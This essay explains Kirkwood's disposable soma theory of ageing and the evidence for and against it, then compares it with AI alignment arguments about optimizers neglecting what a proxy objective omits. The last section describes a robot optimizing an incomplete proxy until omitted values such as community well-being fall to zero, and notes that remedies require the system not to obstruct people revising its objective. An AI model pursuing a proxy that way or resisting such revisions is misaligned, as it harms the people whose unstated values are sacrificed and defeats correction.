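# Kirkwood's disposable soma theory and what optimizers neglect

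## Why natural selection lets bodies age

The British biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed the disposable soma theory in 1977. It holds that animals age because natural selection favours spending limited energy on reproduction over repairing the body indefinitely. The "soma" is all the cells of the body that pass no genes to the next generation. It is disposable because it only has to last long enough for the animal to reproduce. People who write about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) now cite ageing as an example of what a strong search process neglects.

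Ageing, or senescence, is a decline in the body's condition over time, in which the yearly risk of death rises and fertility falls. Both changes reduce the number of descendants an animal leaves, so a variant that aged more slowly would, other things being equal, spread. Most animals still age, even though one would expect selection to have eliminated ageing long ago.

A body takes in energy and can use it to repair damage, as Kirkwood and Cremer (1982) point out in *Cytogerontology Since 1881*, so wear and tear alone doesn't make decline inevitable. The German zoologist August Weismann argued in 1881 that ageing clears away the old to make room for the young. The biologist Peter Medawar later pointed out that this argument is circular, because it assumes that old animals are already worn out, which is what it was meant to explain. It also requires selection for the good of the species to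 overpower selection among individuals, which rarely happens. And most wild animals die of other causes before they are visibly old, so a built-in programme for dying would rarely have taken effect.

### The selection shadow

Weismann's more durable contribution was the distinction between the soma and the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm and so pass genes on. He illustrated it with two closely related colonial algae. In *Pandorina* all the cells are alike and each can reproduce, whereas in *Volvox* only the germ cells can, and the rest of the colony dies. Every animal alive today descends from an unbroken chain of germ cells, so living matter can evidently maintain itself for a very long time. The puzzle is therefore why selection maintains the germ line but not the soma.

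The modern answer starts from extrinsic mortality, meaning death from outside causes such as predators, accidents and infection. If a species didn't age but lost members to such causes at a steady rate of 0.2 a year, about 14% of newborns would reach the age of ten, and fewer than 2% would reach twenty. A gene that did serious harm at twenty would affect almost none of them, so selection against it would be weak. Biologists call these late ages the selection shadow.

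Selection does weaken with age, but the textbook explanation, that few animals survive to old age, is not enough to account for it. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* (Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch, 2016) shows that selection would weaken with age even if nothing ever died. Births keep adding young animals, so the old are always a small share of a growing population. An older animal has also already produced much of its lifetime's offspring, and whatever happens to it now can only affect the remainder.

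In 1952, Medawar proposed that bodies age through mutation accumulation. Harmful mutations arise all the time, and selection removes them faster the more they reduce fitness, that is, success in leaving descendants. A mutation that harms its carriers only late in life barely reduces fitness, so it lingers, and such mutations pile up over many generations. On this account, ageing has no benefit. An animal suffers the accumulated harm only if it lives long enough, through luck or in a protected place such as a zoo.

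In 1957 the American biologist George Williams added a second route, in which a gene helps early in life and does damage later. In the imaginary species above, an animal is about thirteen times as likely to be alive at two as at fifteen, so a gene that adds one birth at two could spread even if it prevented up to thirteen births at fifteen. This is called antagonistic pleiotropy (pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects). Both processes can occur in the same species, but they are different kinds of neglect. Under mutation accumulation, late health is lost because preserving it adds almost nothing to reproductive success, whereas under antagonistic pleiotropy preserving it may add something, but the gene's early benefit adds more.

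### Kirkwood's argument, from errors to energy

Williams's theory left open what these genes do inside a body. Kirkwood's 1977 paper offered an answer, and it began with mistakes in copying.

Cells constantly copy information, and they make errors when they duplicate their DNA, transcribe stretches of it into RNA, and translate the RNA into proteins. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives typical error rates of about one in 100 million for copying DNA, one in a million for transcription and one in 10,000 for translation.

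In 1963 the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested that errors in making proteins could build up until a cell fails. Some of the proteins a cell makes are themselves the machinery for making proteins, so faulty machinery can produce still faultier machinery. Orgel's idea became known as the error catastrophe. If each round of faults causes proportionately fewer new ones, however, the error level stabilizes. A cell can therefore avoid the catastrophe by making proteins accurately enough.

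Accuracy takes energy, however. Cells achieve it partly by proofreading, which means checking products and discarding those that fail, along with the energy used to make them. According to *Proofreading Systems*, high-accuracy proofreading can take as much as 100 times the energy that early experiments had suggested. Cells also seem to stop short of the greatest accuracy that early theory allowed, at a level where the energy needed for more checking balances the waste from errors. The amounts of energy are large, since making proteins takes roughly 30% of a cell's energy by the estimate in *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence*.

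Kirkwood then asked where accuracy is worth the energy it takes. It has to be high in the germ line, because errors there pass to every later generation and would eventually end the lineage, whereas errors in a liver cell are lost when the animal dies. A variant that kept energy-intensive proofreading in its germ cells and relaxed it elsewhere would have more energy for growing and breeding. Its body would deteriorate somewhat, but an accident was likely to destroy that body anyway. Kirkwood therefore described ageing as "an energy-saving strategy of reduced error regulation in somatic cells". He also suggested that cancerous cell lines, which can divide without limit in the laboratory, might have switched the germ line's error correction back on.

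The evidence is mostly against the error catastrophe itself. *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* reports that many experiments in a variety of organisms failed to find more faulty proteins in aged cells than in young ones, although *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence* describes translation as growing more error-prone with age. Kirkwood's economic argument can hold without the error catastrophe. It requires that unrepaired damage builds up, whether in proteins, DNA or teeth, and that repair uses resources.

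Kirkwood and the geneticist Robin Holliday developed the theory in 1979, still largely in terms of cells. During the 1980s it became a general claim about how organisms divide limited resources. The claim rests on what biologists call an allocation trade-off, in which a resource used for one function cannot be used for another. Here the competing functions are reproduction, growth, and somatic maintenance, which covers the repair, renewal and protection of the body's cells and tissues.

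In Kirkwood and Cremer's general version of the argument, even a body that never aged would have a finite expected life because of accidents, and anything invested in maintaining it would be lost when it died. An animal still needs enough repair to keep its body working until it can breed. Beyond some point, though, more repair prepares the body for years the animal will probably not live to see, using energy that could have gone into faster growth or more young. The best level of repair lies between these extremes, and they argue that for animals that breed repeatedly, it is below what the body would need to last indefinitely. Unrepaired damage therefore builds up, and the animal ages.

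Kirkwood and Cremer say energy needn't be scarce for this to work, since even a well-fed animal would do better to put the surplus into offspring. *A unified framework for evolutionary genetic and physiological theories of aging* (Lemaître, Moorad and colleagues, 2024) lists limited resources as a necessary condition. The two positions are probably closer than they sound. An animal with plenty of food still can't use the same unit of energy for both repair and reproduction, and that is enough for the argument. Only an animal that could run both at full capacity would escape the trade-off.

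Lemaître and colleagues argue persuasively that the disposable soma theory is compatible with antagonistic pleiotropy, although textbooks often present the two as rivals. A gene that shifts energy from maintenance to growth lets its carriers mature earlier or larger and start breeding sooner, but it also leads to damage that harms them late in life. Williams described this same pattern of early benefit and late harm from a single gene. The disposable soma theory adds the physiology that explains how the gene produces both effects.

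Other biologists had argued that the theories should be kept apart because Kirkwood's needs a separate soma and germ line, many genes influence ageing, and damage starts to build up at once instead of appearing late. Lemaître and colleagues find none of these points incompatible with antagonistic pleiotropy. Kirkwood and Cremer had already linked the theories in 1982, when they identified Williams's genes with those that set the level of repair. But not all antagonistic pleiotropy fits Kirkwood's theory, because it can work without any budget. In the developmental theory of ageing, for example, harm can come from genes that stay too active after performing their early function.

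### A worked model

A small model shows how the balance comes out. It is an illustration with invented numbers and describes no real species.

An animal puts a share *s* of its energy into repair and the rest into reproduction, so it has *b*(1 − *s*) births a year, where *b* is what it could manage with no repair at all. Its death rate at age *x* is *m* + *kx*. Here *m* is extrinsic mortality, the same at every age, and *k* is the speed at which ageing adds to it. Repair slows ageing according to

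*k* = 0.1(1 − *s*/0.5)²

so an animal that spends half its energy on repair doesn't age. The chance of being alive at age *x* is exp(−*mx* − *kx*²/2). Adding up that chance over all ages gives the expected length of life, and multiplying by the yearly births gives expected lifetime births, which serve here as the measure of fitness.

If *m* is 0.2 a year, an animal with full repair lives 5 years on average and has 2.5*b* births. With *s* at 0.36, it lives about 4.3 years and has about 2.78*b* births, the most that any share allows. Selection in this model would therefore produce an animal that ages, even though the animal has enough energy to maintain a body that doesn't. It still spends 36% of its energy on repair, which is a substantial share but too little for a body that lasts.

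If extrinsic mortality is halved to 0.1, the best share rises to about 0.47, which gives about 5.13*b* births, compared with 5*b* for full repair. A lasting body is worth more when life is safer, and the animal ages far more slowly, with *k* falling to less than a twentieth of its earlier value. Kirkwood and Cremer expected this pattern, in which dangerous surroundings favour quick breeding and early decay.

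The shift depends on the choice of lifetime births as the yardstick, though. As Annette Baudisch's monograph *Inevitable aging?* explains, that measure suits a population whose size stays constant. In a population that grows freely, the usual measure is its growth rate *r*, which gives extra weight to early births because early offspring start breeding sooner. In this model *r* is the number that satisfies

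*b*(1 − *s*) ∫ exp(−(*r* + *m*)*x* − *kx*²/2) d*x* = 1

with the integral running over all ages. Extrinsic mortality and growth rate appear only as a sum. If *m* goes up by 0.1, then *r* goes down by 0.1 whatever the animal spends on repair, and the best share stays where it was. With *b* at about 0.36 births a year, for instance, the best *s* is 0.36 at both levels of mortality. The population holds steady at *m* = 0.2 and grows by about 10% a year at *m* = 0.1. Wensink and colleagues prove this in general for mortality that strikes all ages alike.

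So the trade-off alone doesn't imply that more predators lead to faster ageing. That conclusion follows if crowding keeps the population steady in certain ways, such as by cutting every newborn's chance of survival equally, or if the added danger is greater at some ages than at others. The case for some ageing is stronger, because *s* stays below 0.5 under either measure.

### When a body that doesn't age would win

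Even that conclusion depends on the squared term in the formula for *k*, which means that each further unit of energy spent on repair prevents less ageing as the animal approaches full repair. If repair slowed ageing linearly instead, the formula would be *k* = 0.1(1 − *s*/0.5). The table gives lifetime births in multiples of *b* under both assumptions.

| Share spent on repair | Diminishing returns, *m* = 0.2 | Diminishing returns, *m* = 0.1 | Straight line, *m* = 0.2 | Straight line, *m* = 0.1 |
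| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.13 | 2.55 | 3.13 |
| 0.36 | 2.78 | 4.44 | 2.27 | 3.15 |
| 0.47 | 2.63 | 5.13 | 2.36 | 3.88 |
| 0.5 (no ageing) | 2.50 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |

At *m* = 0.1, full repair is clearly best with the straight line. An animal that cuts *s* from 0.5 to 0.49 gains 2% in yearly births under either assumption. With diminishing returns, the cut shortens its expected life by only about 0.4%, so it is worth making. With the straight line, it shortens expected life by more than 13%, which outweighs the extra births. At *m* = 0.2, the straight line makes full repair better than any modest reduction but slightly worse than no repair at all.

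Kirkwood and others had argued that some ageing must always be the better strategy, because a very slow decline does harm only in a distant future that hardly counts. Sozou and Seymour (2004), in *To age or not to age*, tested that argument mathematically and found that it fails under some conditions. They varied the timing of decline rather than the returns to repair. Not ageing is locally optimal, meaning better than all similar strategies, if the decline that ageing would bring starts early enough or proceeds fast enough; otherwise, some ageing is better. The conditions become stricter as the decline changes from a steady slide into a long healthy period followed by a sudden collapse, but Sozou and Seymour found such conditions for every shape of decline they tried. Both their model and the straight-line model compare the early benefit of a little ageing with its later harm.

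Day (2004), in *To Age or Not to Age*, a commentary on their paper, calls the result so simple that it borders on the obvious. A gene that helps early in life and does harm later spreads if the benefit outweighs the harm, and sometimes it doesn't. Day suggests that ageing is still so common because real organisms face many such trade-offs at once, and some of them will favour ageing. Once an animal ages for any reason, it is less likely to reach late ages, so the next gene that trades late health for early gain does less harm on average. Mutation accumulation can start the same process without any trade-off.

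The straight-line model behaves this way. Suppose *m* stays at 0.1 and accumulated mutations add 0.02 to *k*, a fifth of the ageing rate of an animal that does no repair, in a form that repair can't fix. Lifetime births then drop from 5*b* to about 2.7*b* with full repair, but only from 3.1*b* to 2.9*b* with no repair. No repair is now the best strategy, because a modest amount of ageing from mutations has made the rest no longer worth preventing.

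Day guessed that Sozou and Seymour's result would not hold in a fuller theory. Baudisch's monograph gives more support to the possibility of not ageing, but its models assume a population already at its evolutionary optimum and leave out mutation accumulation, so they don't directly answer Day's objection. When maintenance takes few resources, a body that holds its condition does better in these models than one that declines, and greater external danger can even change the best strategy from ageing to not ageing, the reverse of what Williams expected. In the models, the species most likely not to age are those that keep growing after they begin to breed.

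## Experiments for and against the theory

Kirkwood's theory distinctively predicts that an animal that moves resources into maintenance will age later or more slowly, and will reproduce less as a result. Lemaître and colleagues contrast this with the theory's main rival, which explains ageing without any limit on resources. Much of the evidence usually cited for Kirkwood tests only the weaker claim that long life and early breeding trade off, which antagonistic pleiotropy would also predict, whatever the mechanism.

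### Islands, flies and larger broods

The biologist Steven Austad compared opossums on Sapelo Island, off the coast of Georgia, with opossums on the mainland. The island had no predators, and its opossums had lived apart from their mainland relatives for roughly 4,000 generations. The island opossums survived longer, bred more slowly and developed biochemical signs of ageing later. But the island differs from the mainland in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that the lack of predators caused these differences.

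Stephen Stearns and colleagues avoided this problem by using fruit flies. For 60 generations they imposed high random mortality on some populations and low random mortality on others. The high-mortality flies evolved to mature earlier, breed sooner and live shorter lives. Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, call this result strikingly similar to that of the opossum comparison. The experiment could have turned out differently, because danger that strikes all ages equally need not change the best level of repair. Mc Auley (2024), in *The evolution of ageing*, notes that lower predation has not slowed ageing in every species studied, and that theorists still disagree about how crowding affects the outcome.

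Other fly experiments select directly on the age of breeding by starting each generation from eggs laid by old flies, so only flies that survive and stay fertile contribute. Austad and Hoffman describe one set of such lines that lived longer and reproduced less when young, as expected. In another set, the flies lived longer with no loss of early reproduction. But their larvae did worse when competing with larvae from short-lived, early-breeding lines, so there was still a trade-off, which counting eggs would not have revealed.

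These experiments show that genes that lengthen life tend to impair something earlier in life. Maklakov and Chapman (2019) point out in *Evolution of ageing as a tangle of trade-offs* that they don't show that energy is the link. Field biologists have come closer to showing this by giving parents extra young to raise. On the Swedish island of Gotland, collared flycatchers with enlarged broods laid smaller clutches later in life than control birds did. In some other birds, and in bank voles, extra young lowered the parents' survival. In several other mammals, the parents were unharmed, but their offspring were smaller or died more often. Because the experimenters chose which parents got the extra young, differences in the parents' health can't explain these results. It is still unknown whether the overworked parents had cut back on repair.

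Dobson (2023), in *The sense behind senescence*, uses honey bees as an example of the theory. Summer workers live for about a month, and winter workers live four or five times as long. Summer workers also face more hazards, so they might die sooner from accidents rather than from faster ageing. The biologist Jack da Silva used records of hundreds of marked bees to separate the two causes. He found that outside hazards explained only part of the gap and that summer bees also age faster. This pattern would appear if a bee adjusted its repair to how long it was likely to live, but da Silva's analysis inferred ageing from deaths and did not measure energy use.

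### Long-lived worms

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the theory comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm that rarely lives longer than a month. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues found that worms with a mutation in the gene *daf-2* typically live more than twice as long as normal ones. The gene encodes a receptor for insulin-like hormones, which promote growth and reproduction when food is available.

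Closer counts showed that the long-lived mutants reproduce less than normal worms, which was not apparent at first. *A demographic analysis of the fitness cost of extended longevity* (Chen, Senturk and colleagues, 2007) compared 1,000 normal worms with two kinds of long-lived mutant. The *daf-2* mutants lived 111% longer on average, and their net reproductive rate was 18% lower. Mutants in another gene, *clk-1*, lived only 27% longer, and their rate was 44% lower. Both results go in the direction Kirkwood's theory predicts. The amounts are harder to reconcile with a simple exchange of offspring for years, since the mutants with the larger drop in reproduction had the smaller gain in lifespan, though each gene also affects other things.

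In 2002 Andrew Dillin, Douglas Crawford and Kenyon extended worms' lives without reducing their fertility. They used RNA interference, feeding the worms bacteria that make double-stranded RNA matching *daf-2* to reduce the gene's activity. Worms that ate these bacteria from early in life lived longer but had fewer offspring in early adulthood. Worms that started only after reaching maturity had the same increase in lifespan, which roughly doubled, and had as many offspring as usual. If long life required energy taken from reproduction, the second group should have had fewer offspring too.

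In 1999 Honor Hsin and Kenyon tested the energy explanation more directly by using a laser to kill the cells that would have become a worm's germ line. The worms were sterile and lived longer, as one would expect if energy saved on eggs had gone into repair. But when they removed the whole gonad, including the tissue around the germ cells, the worms were just as sterile and lived no longer than normal. The usual interpretation is that the germ cells and the surrounding tissue send signals with opposite effects on lifespan. A defender of Kirkwood can answer that such signals may be how a body directs its resources, but giving up reproduction was still not enough to lengthen the worms' lives.

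Maklakov and Chapman add cases from fruit flies. Flies engineered to produce fewer reactive oxygen molecules, which damage cells, lived longer without becoming less fertile or less active. Torin, a drug that blocks a growth-promoting pathway called TOR, also made fertile flies live longer without reducing their reproduction.

### The search for hidden costs

Defenders of the trade-off reply that laboratory worms have steady temperatures, plenty of food and no competitors, so a cost that would matter in nature could go unnoticed. The evidence supports this reply well for worms that carry a mutation all their lives. Jenkins, McColl and Lithgow (2004), in *Fitness cost of extended lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that *daf-2* mutants had much lower fitness even in the laboratory. Austad and Hoffman report that when such mutants shared a population with normal worms, the mutants died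 out within four generations under constant feeding and within three when food came in pulses. One would not expect this from the offspring counts alone, because mutants that started as half the population and had 20% fewer offspring per generation would still make up about 29% of it after four generations. Austad and Hoffman point out that the losses fall early in life, when selection is strongest.

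Scarce food also put another long-lived mutant, *age-1*, at a disadvantage. It competed equally well with normal worms when food was abundant but quickly disappeared when food was intermittent. However, Savory, Benton and colleagues (2014), in *Stressful environments can indirectly select for increased longevity*, found that the same mutant outcompeted normal worms when food was plentiful and the population was periodically exposed to heat. In yeast, 65% of the strains that live longer because they lack a single gene lose to ordinary yeast in direct competition. So mutations that lengthen life often make an organism less competitive, but whether they do depends on the environment.

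None of this answers Dillin's result, because these mutants have altered genes from birth, whereas Dillin's second group developed normally. Several later experiments therefore looked for harmful effects in worms treated only as adults. In *Experimentally reduced insulin/IGF-1 signaling in adulthood extends lifespan of parents* (2019), Lind, Ravindran and colleagues counted an average of 317 offspring from treated worms and 311 from untreated ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. This comparison could miss a harmful effect, because these worms are hermaphrodites that fertilize their own eggs and make only about 300 sperm, so sperm may limit their offspring before energy does. But Lind and colleagues also supplied males, which roughly doubled the counts, and the treated worms still had no fewer offspring (631, against 596 for untreated worms). In three strains, the offspring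 of unmated treated worms also had more young than the offspring of untreated worms.

Among the mated worms, more of the treated ones died because larvae hatched inside them, and the treatment no longer lengthened life once Lind and colleagues counted those deaths.

In *Ageing as "early-life inertia"* (2021), Carlsson, Ivimey-Cook and colleagues tested the hidden-cost reply by varying the worms' temperature and light. They started the treatment either in the egg or at adulthood, and in one experiment the worms first grew up in stable conditions.

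| Treatment began | Conditions | Median life, untreated | Median life, treated | Effect on offspring number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the egg | Variable throughout | 9 days | 12 days | Fewer |
| At adulthood | Variable throughout | 8 days | 10.5 days | None detected |
| At adulthood | Stable, then variable | 9 days | 13 days | None detected |

The gains in lifespan were much smaller than in comfortable conditions, with the longest-lived treated worms reaching 19 days at most, compared with 57 days before. As in comfortable conditions, the drawback appeared only when treatment began in the egg.

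Carlsson and colleagues did not restrict food, the condition that matters most to a theory about energy. Sultanova, Shen and colleagues (2025) did so in *Optimising Age-Specific Insulin Signalling to Slow Down Reproductive Ageing Increases Fitness*, taking food away for nine hours on alternate days during the first week of adulthood. Fasting reduced early reproduction, but lowering *daf-2* activity did not reduce it further and increased the number of offspring late in life. The study also gives the theory some support, because both fasting and the *daf-2* treatment reduced the activity of genes involved in building new molecules in early adulthood. Sultanova and colleagues accept that this is at least partly what one would expect if resources were moving from growth to maintenance.

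Maintaining the body better might also do harm that takes many generations to appear, for instance if it leaves a worm's germ line less well protected. *Multigenerational downregulation of insulin/IGF-1 signaling in adulthood improves lineage survival* describes a test of 400 lines of worms over 40 generations. Half of the lines were treated, and fewer of these died out than of the untreated lines.

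These results make it hard to maintain that every gain in lifespan requires having fewer offspring. But the evidence is narrow, because the follow-ups to Dillin all share an author, the biologist Alexei Maklakov, and all concern one gene in one species. That species may also be unusual, since recent work suggests that after breeding, the worm breaks down its own intestine to make yolk that can feed larvae, which is closer to how a Pacific salmon dies than to how humans age.

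If lowering *daf-2* activity in adulthood has no drawbacks, one would expect selection to have lowered it already. Carlsson and colleagues largely explain why it has not. The extra days came after the worms had stopped reproducing, so they added almost nothing to fitness. Treated worms can have more young late in life if they mate, but males make up only about 0.3% of wild populations. The benefit to offspring that Lind and colleagues found in stable conditions also largely disappeared when the parents grew up in variable ones. Selection seems to have neglected late-life health in these worms mainly because improving it would not have raised fitness, whereas in Kirkwood's account better maintenance would raise fitness in some ways but lower it more in others.

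### Processes that run on too long

The main rival to Kirkwood's theory, the developmental theory of ageing, starts from the weakness of natural selection late in life. It holds that selection tunes the body's processes for growth and early reproduction, and that these processes do harm when they continue into later life. Maklakov and Chapman call this a trade-off of function rather than energy. They trace it to an example Williams gave in 1957, of a gene that helps a young animal lay down calcium in its bones but later causes calcium to build up in its arteries. Switching the gene off after the animal has grown up would stop the damage and take no extra energy, but selection at late ages is too weak to produce the switch.

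The cancer researcher Mikhail Blagosklonny developed a version of this idea in 2006 under the name hyperfunction. He argued that old bodies suffer from too much activity, driven mainly by the TOR pathway, whereas most theories of ageing describe a body that gradually fails. Gems (2022), in *The hyperfunction theory*, gives the example of the eye's lens, which keeps growing throughout adulthood. As it thickens, older people lose the ability to focus on nearby objects. Blagosklonny called such a process a "quasi-program" because genes control its orderly progress but it serves no purpose.

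The two theories differ over what should happen when someone intervenes in an adult. If Kirkwood is right, better maintenance should reduce reproduction. If the developmental theory is right, turning down an overactive process could lengthen life without reducing reproduction, or even while increasing it. The experiments on adult worms favour the developmental theory on this point.

The evidence for the hyperfunction theory is thinner outside worms. *A brief history of the hyperfunction theory of aging and future directions* (de Magalhães, 2026) cites rapamycin, which inhibits TOR and extends lifespan more effectively than any other drug found so far. But a drug that restrains growth might also free resources for repair, so its success is compatible with either theory. Stronger evidence comes from mice with only one working copy of a gene for an antioxidant enzyme. They suffer more oxidative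 damage than normal mice but don't die sooner, which counts against any theory in which accumulated damage causes ageing, including Kirkwood's. De Magalhães, who proposed a developmental theory independently of Blagosklonny, concedes that its relevance to human disease is far from established and that clear cases such as the lens are exceptions. A decisive test would be to engineer mice that make far fewer molecular errors. If they lived two or three times as long and aged more slowly throughout the body, that would be strong evidence against the hyperfunction theory.

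### Where opinion stands

Specialists have not settled on one mechanism of ageing. Gems calls the disposable soma theory unproven and doubts that it describes a major cause of ageing, while de Magalhães acknowledges that developmental theories remain outside the field's dominant frameworks. Mc Auley finds evidence for each of the classic theories and suggests that the best explanation depends on the species and how it lives. Melike Dönertaş and Linda Partridge take a similarly broad view in their review *Evolutionary genetics of ageing* (*Nature Reviews Genetics*, May 2026). According to the Leibniz Institute on Aging's summary, *Ageing in the selection shadow*, ageing has several causes, including limited energy, late-acting mutations, and pathways that selection optimized for youth and that stay active in later life.

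These accounts share the premise that selection weakens with age, which is the most secure part of the subject. Lemaître and colleagues slightly overstate the agreement when they call this premise unchallenged for populations made up of different ages. Mc Auley describes a minority approach that measures fitness by how quickly a population recovers from disturbance, and by that measure selection can be strong late in life as well as early. The main dispute is over Kirkwood's more specific claim that ageing results chiefly from how bodies allocate energy. The brood experiments make a trade-off of this kind likely in wild animals, but the adult worms show that it isn't universal. Maklakov and Chapman argue that to establish energy allocation as the main cause, researchers would have to show that animals divert energy from maintenance to reproduction, and then identify how that makes them age.

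## The lesson drawn for AI

Writers on AI alignment cite ageing as an example of what an optimizer neglects, usually without mentioning Kirkwood or the disposable soma. They use "optimizer" to mean any process that searches for things that score high on some measure, called its objective. Natural selection is one example, with fitness as its objective, and the training of a neural network is another. They conclude that an optimizer neglects whatever its objective does not reward. This is simpler than Kirkwood's argument and differs from it in one important respect.

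### The starving elephants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, discusses old elephants in his 2007 essay on evolution, *An Alien God*. These elephants starve once they lose their last set of teeth. Yudkowsky points out that making this death quick, numbing the animal, or giving it pleasant dreams wouldn't change how much it reproduces. But genes become common only by leaving more copies of themselves, so a gene that only made this death painless would have no advantage. Yudkowsky makes the same point about wasps that paralyse caterpillars for their larvae to eat alive. Anaesthetizing the caterpillar as well would require almost no extra resources from the wasp.

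The essay is about evolution and doesn't mention AI. Yudkowsky and others repeat the example in *Evolution As Alien God*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. They want to correct readers who imagine evolution as a helpful spirit that improves species. By analogy, people who train an AI system hard on one measure shouldn't expect it to preserve other things they value just because doing so would take few resources.

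Kirkwood's theory could help explain why an elephant runs out of teeth. Yudkowsky asks why the death that follows is painful, and the example is striking because no trade-off explains the pain.

### Human enhancement and longer life

The literature on human enhancement is closer to Kirkwood's theory. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) ask of any proposed enhancement why humans have not already evolved it. They liken evolution to a great engineer and argue that a change that looks like an easy improvement probably has a hidden drawback, unless one can explain why evolution has not made it. The explanation may be that the environment has changed and an old trade-off no longer suits it, that evolution could not have produced the trait, or that the trait serves what people value better than it serves fitness. Bostrom and Sandberg call the last case value discordance.

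They count longevity among the traits that may make a person's life go better. Their account of value discordance covers traits that would not have raised fitness and traits that would have raised it too little to evolve to the level people would choose. The elephant example involves only the first kind.

Bostrom and Sandberg treat DNA repair as a changed trade-off. More repair would reduce cancer-causing mutations, and scientists might achieve it by making existing repair genes more active or by borrowing genes from *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium with unusual repair abilities. But repair uses energy, and one well-studied pathway can damage the cell by depleting its energy supply. Extra repair may therefore have done more harm than good for ancestors who were often short of food, but it may be more worthwhile now.

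I think value discordance comes into this case too.

On Kirkwood and Cremer's account, selection would favor using even surplus food to produce offspring. People might use it for repair instead because they want long lives more than as many descendants as possible.

In a 2015 mailing-list post, *Are Limited Lifespans An Evolutionary Adaptation?*, Sandberg considered what different causes of ageing would imply for life extension. Sandberg was replying to news of simulations in which limited lifespans evolved because long-lived parents used up resources that their offspring needed. If ageing were an adaptation of that kind, Sandberg wrote, evolution would clearly have different goals from ours, and slowing ageing would be less likely to have nasty side effects. Sandberg doubted this, because ageing looks too sloppy to be controlled by a timer. If ageing instead comes from "evolution not caring",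 fixing it may also have no inherent side effects, but there is less reason to expect a few simple causes. Kirkwood's theory, which the post doesn't consider, is less encouraging because it implies that slowing ageing would take resources from something else.

### What happens to whatever a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the general claim, applied to AI. It models a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about *L* attributes of the world but can include only *J* of them, fewer than *L*, in the robot's objective. That objective is a proxy, which stands in for what the person wants but captures only part of it.

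Their assumptions matter for the comparison with biology. The person's utility rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a minimum. The attributes also compete for limited resources. A function *C* increases with each of them, and only states where *C* is zero or less are possible. The proxy rises with every attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest. The robot keeps increasing the proxy, either to its maximum or without limit.

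Under these assumptions, if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would make room to raise an included attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that the final state is not necessarily bad.

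Two further conditions are needed to guarantee serious harm. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall very low. If it can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually push the person's utility below any given level.

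Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing the proxy ends with revenue and engagement at about 7 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total utility of about 14. During the optimization, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

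That early rise suggests that an incomplete proxy can be useful if the optimization is weak enough. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalizes this idea. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on present conditions if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

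How quickly the harm arrives may depend on how the proxy goes wrong. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) give an example where extreme gaps between proxy and goal are relatively common, and the rate of over-optimization depends on how common they are. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This is a good reason for caution, but if nobody can locate that point, it is hard to see how anyone would decide where to set the limit.

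Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the robot has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The other is for the person to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This works for a while if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, gives up one attribute only to gain another, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. Natural selection has "no advocate for the elephants anywhere in the system," as Yudkowsky writes in *An Alien God*, so nobody is there to make such revisions.

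### Omission and underinvestment

The result about minimums applies only to attributes the proxy leaves out entirely. Kirkwood's theory describes a different case, which a small example illustrates. Suppose a budget of 100 is split between two things, *a* and *b*, and the true value of the result is √*a* + √*b*. The table gives the highest-scoring split under each of several objectives.

| Objective | Spent on *a* | Spent on *b* | True value |
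| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| √*a* | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| √*a* + 0.2√*b* | 96.2 | 3.8 | 11.8 |
| √*a* + 0.5√*b* | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| √*a* + √*b* | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| *a* + 0.2*b* | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

When the objective is √*a* alone, the optimizer omits *b* entirely because spending on *b* adds nothing to the objective. When the objective is √*a* + 0.2√*b*, the optimizer spends on *b* only until another unit would add more if spent on *a*. This underinvestment matches Kirkwood's account of the body, in which selection favors somatic maintenance, but less than would be best for the body.

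Omission and underinvestment can produce the same result. Under the objective *a* + 0.2*b*, a unit of *b* always adds a fifth as much as a unit of *a*, so *b* again gets nothing. The difference would show if each unit of the budget produced ten times as much *b*. The whole budget would then go to *b* under this objective, but *b* would still get nothing under √*a* alone. A larger budget doesn't help with omission either. With a budget of 1,000, *b* still gets nothing under √*a*, but it gets about 38 under √*a* + 0.2√*b*.

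The slogan that an optimizer neglects what its objective does not reward describes omission, so in biology it fits mutation accumulation, where late health adds almost nothing to fitness, better than the disposable soma. Even for mutation accumulation, the match with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is loose. In their model, an omitted attribute falls because something else gains from its resources, but nothing has to gain from the decline under mutation accumulation or from the elephant's painful death.

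Kirkwood's theory also fits their model poorly because they assume that more of any attribute always leaves fewer resources for the others, whereas up to a point more maintenance means more offspring. A version of the slogan that fits Kirkwood would be that an optimizer stops putting resources into something once they would do more for its objective elsewhere, even if people would want it to continue.

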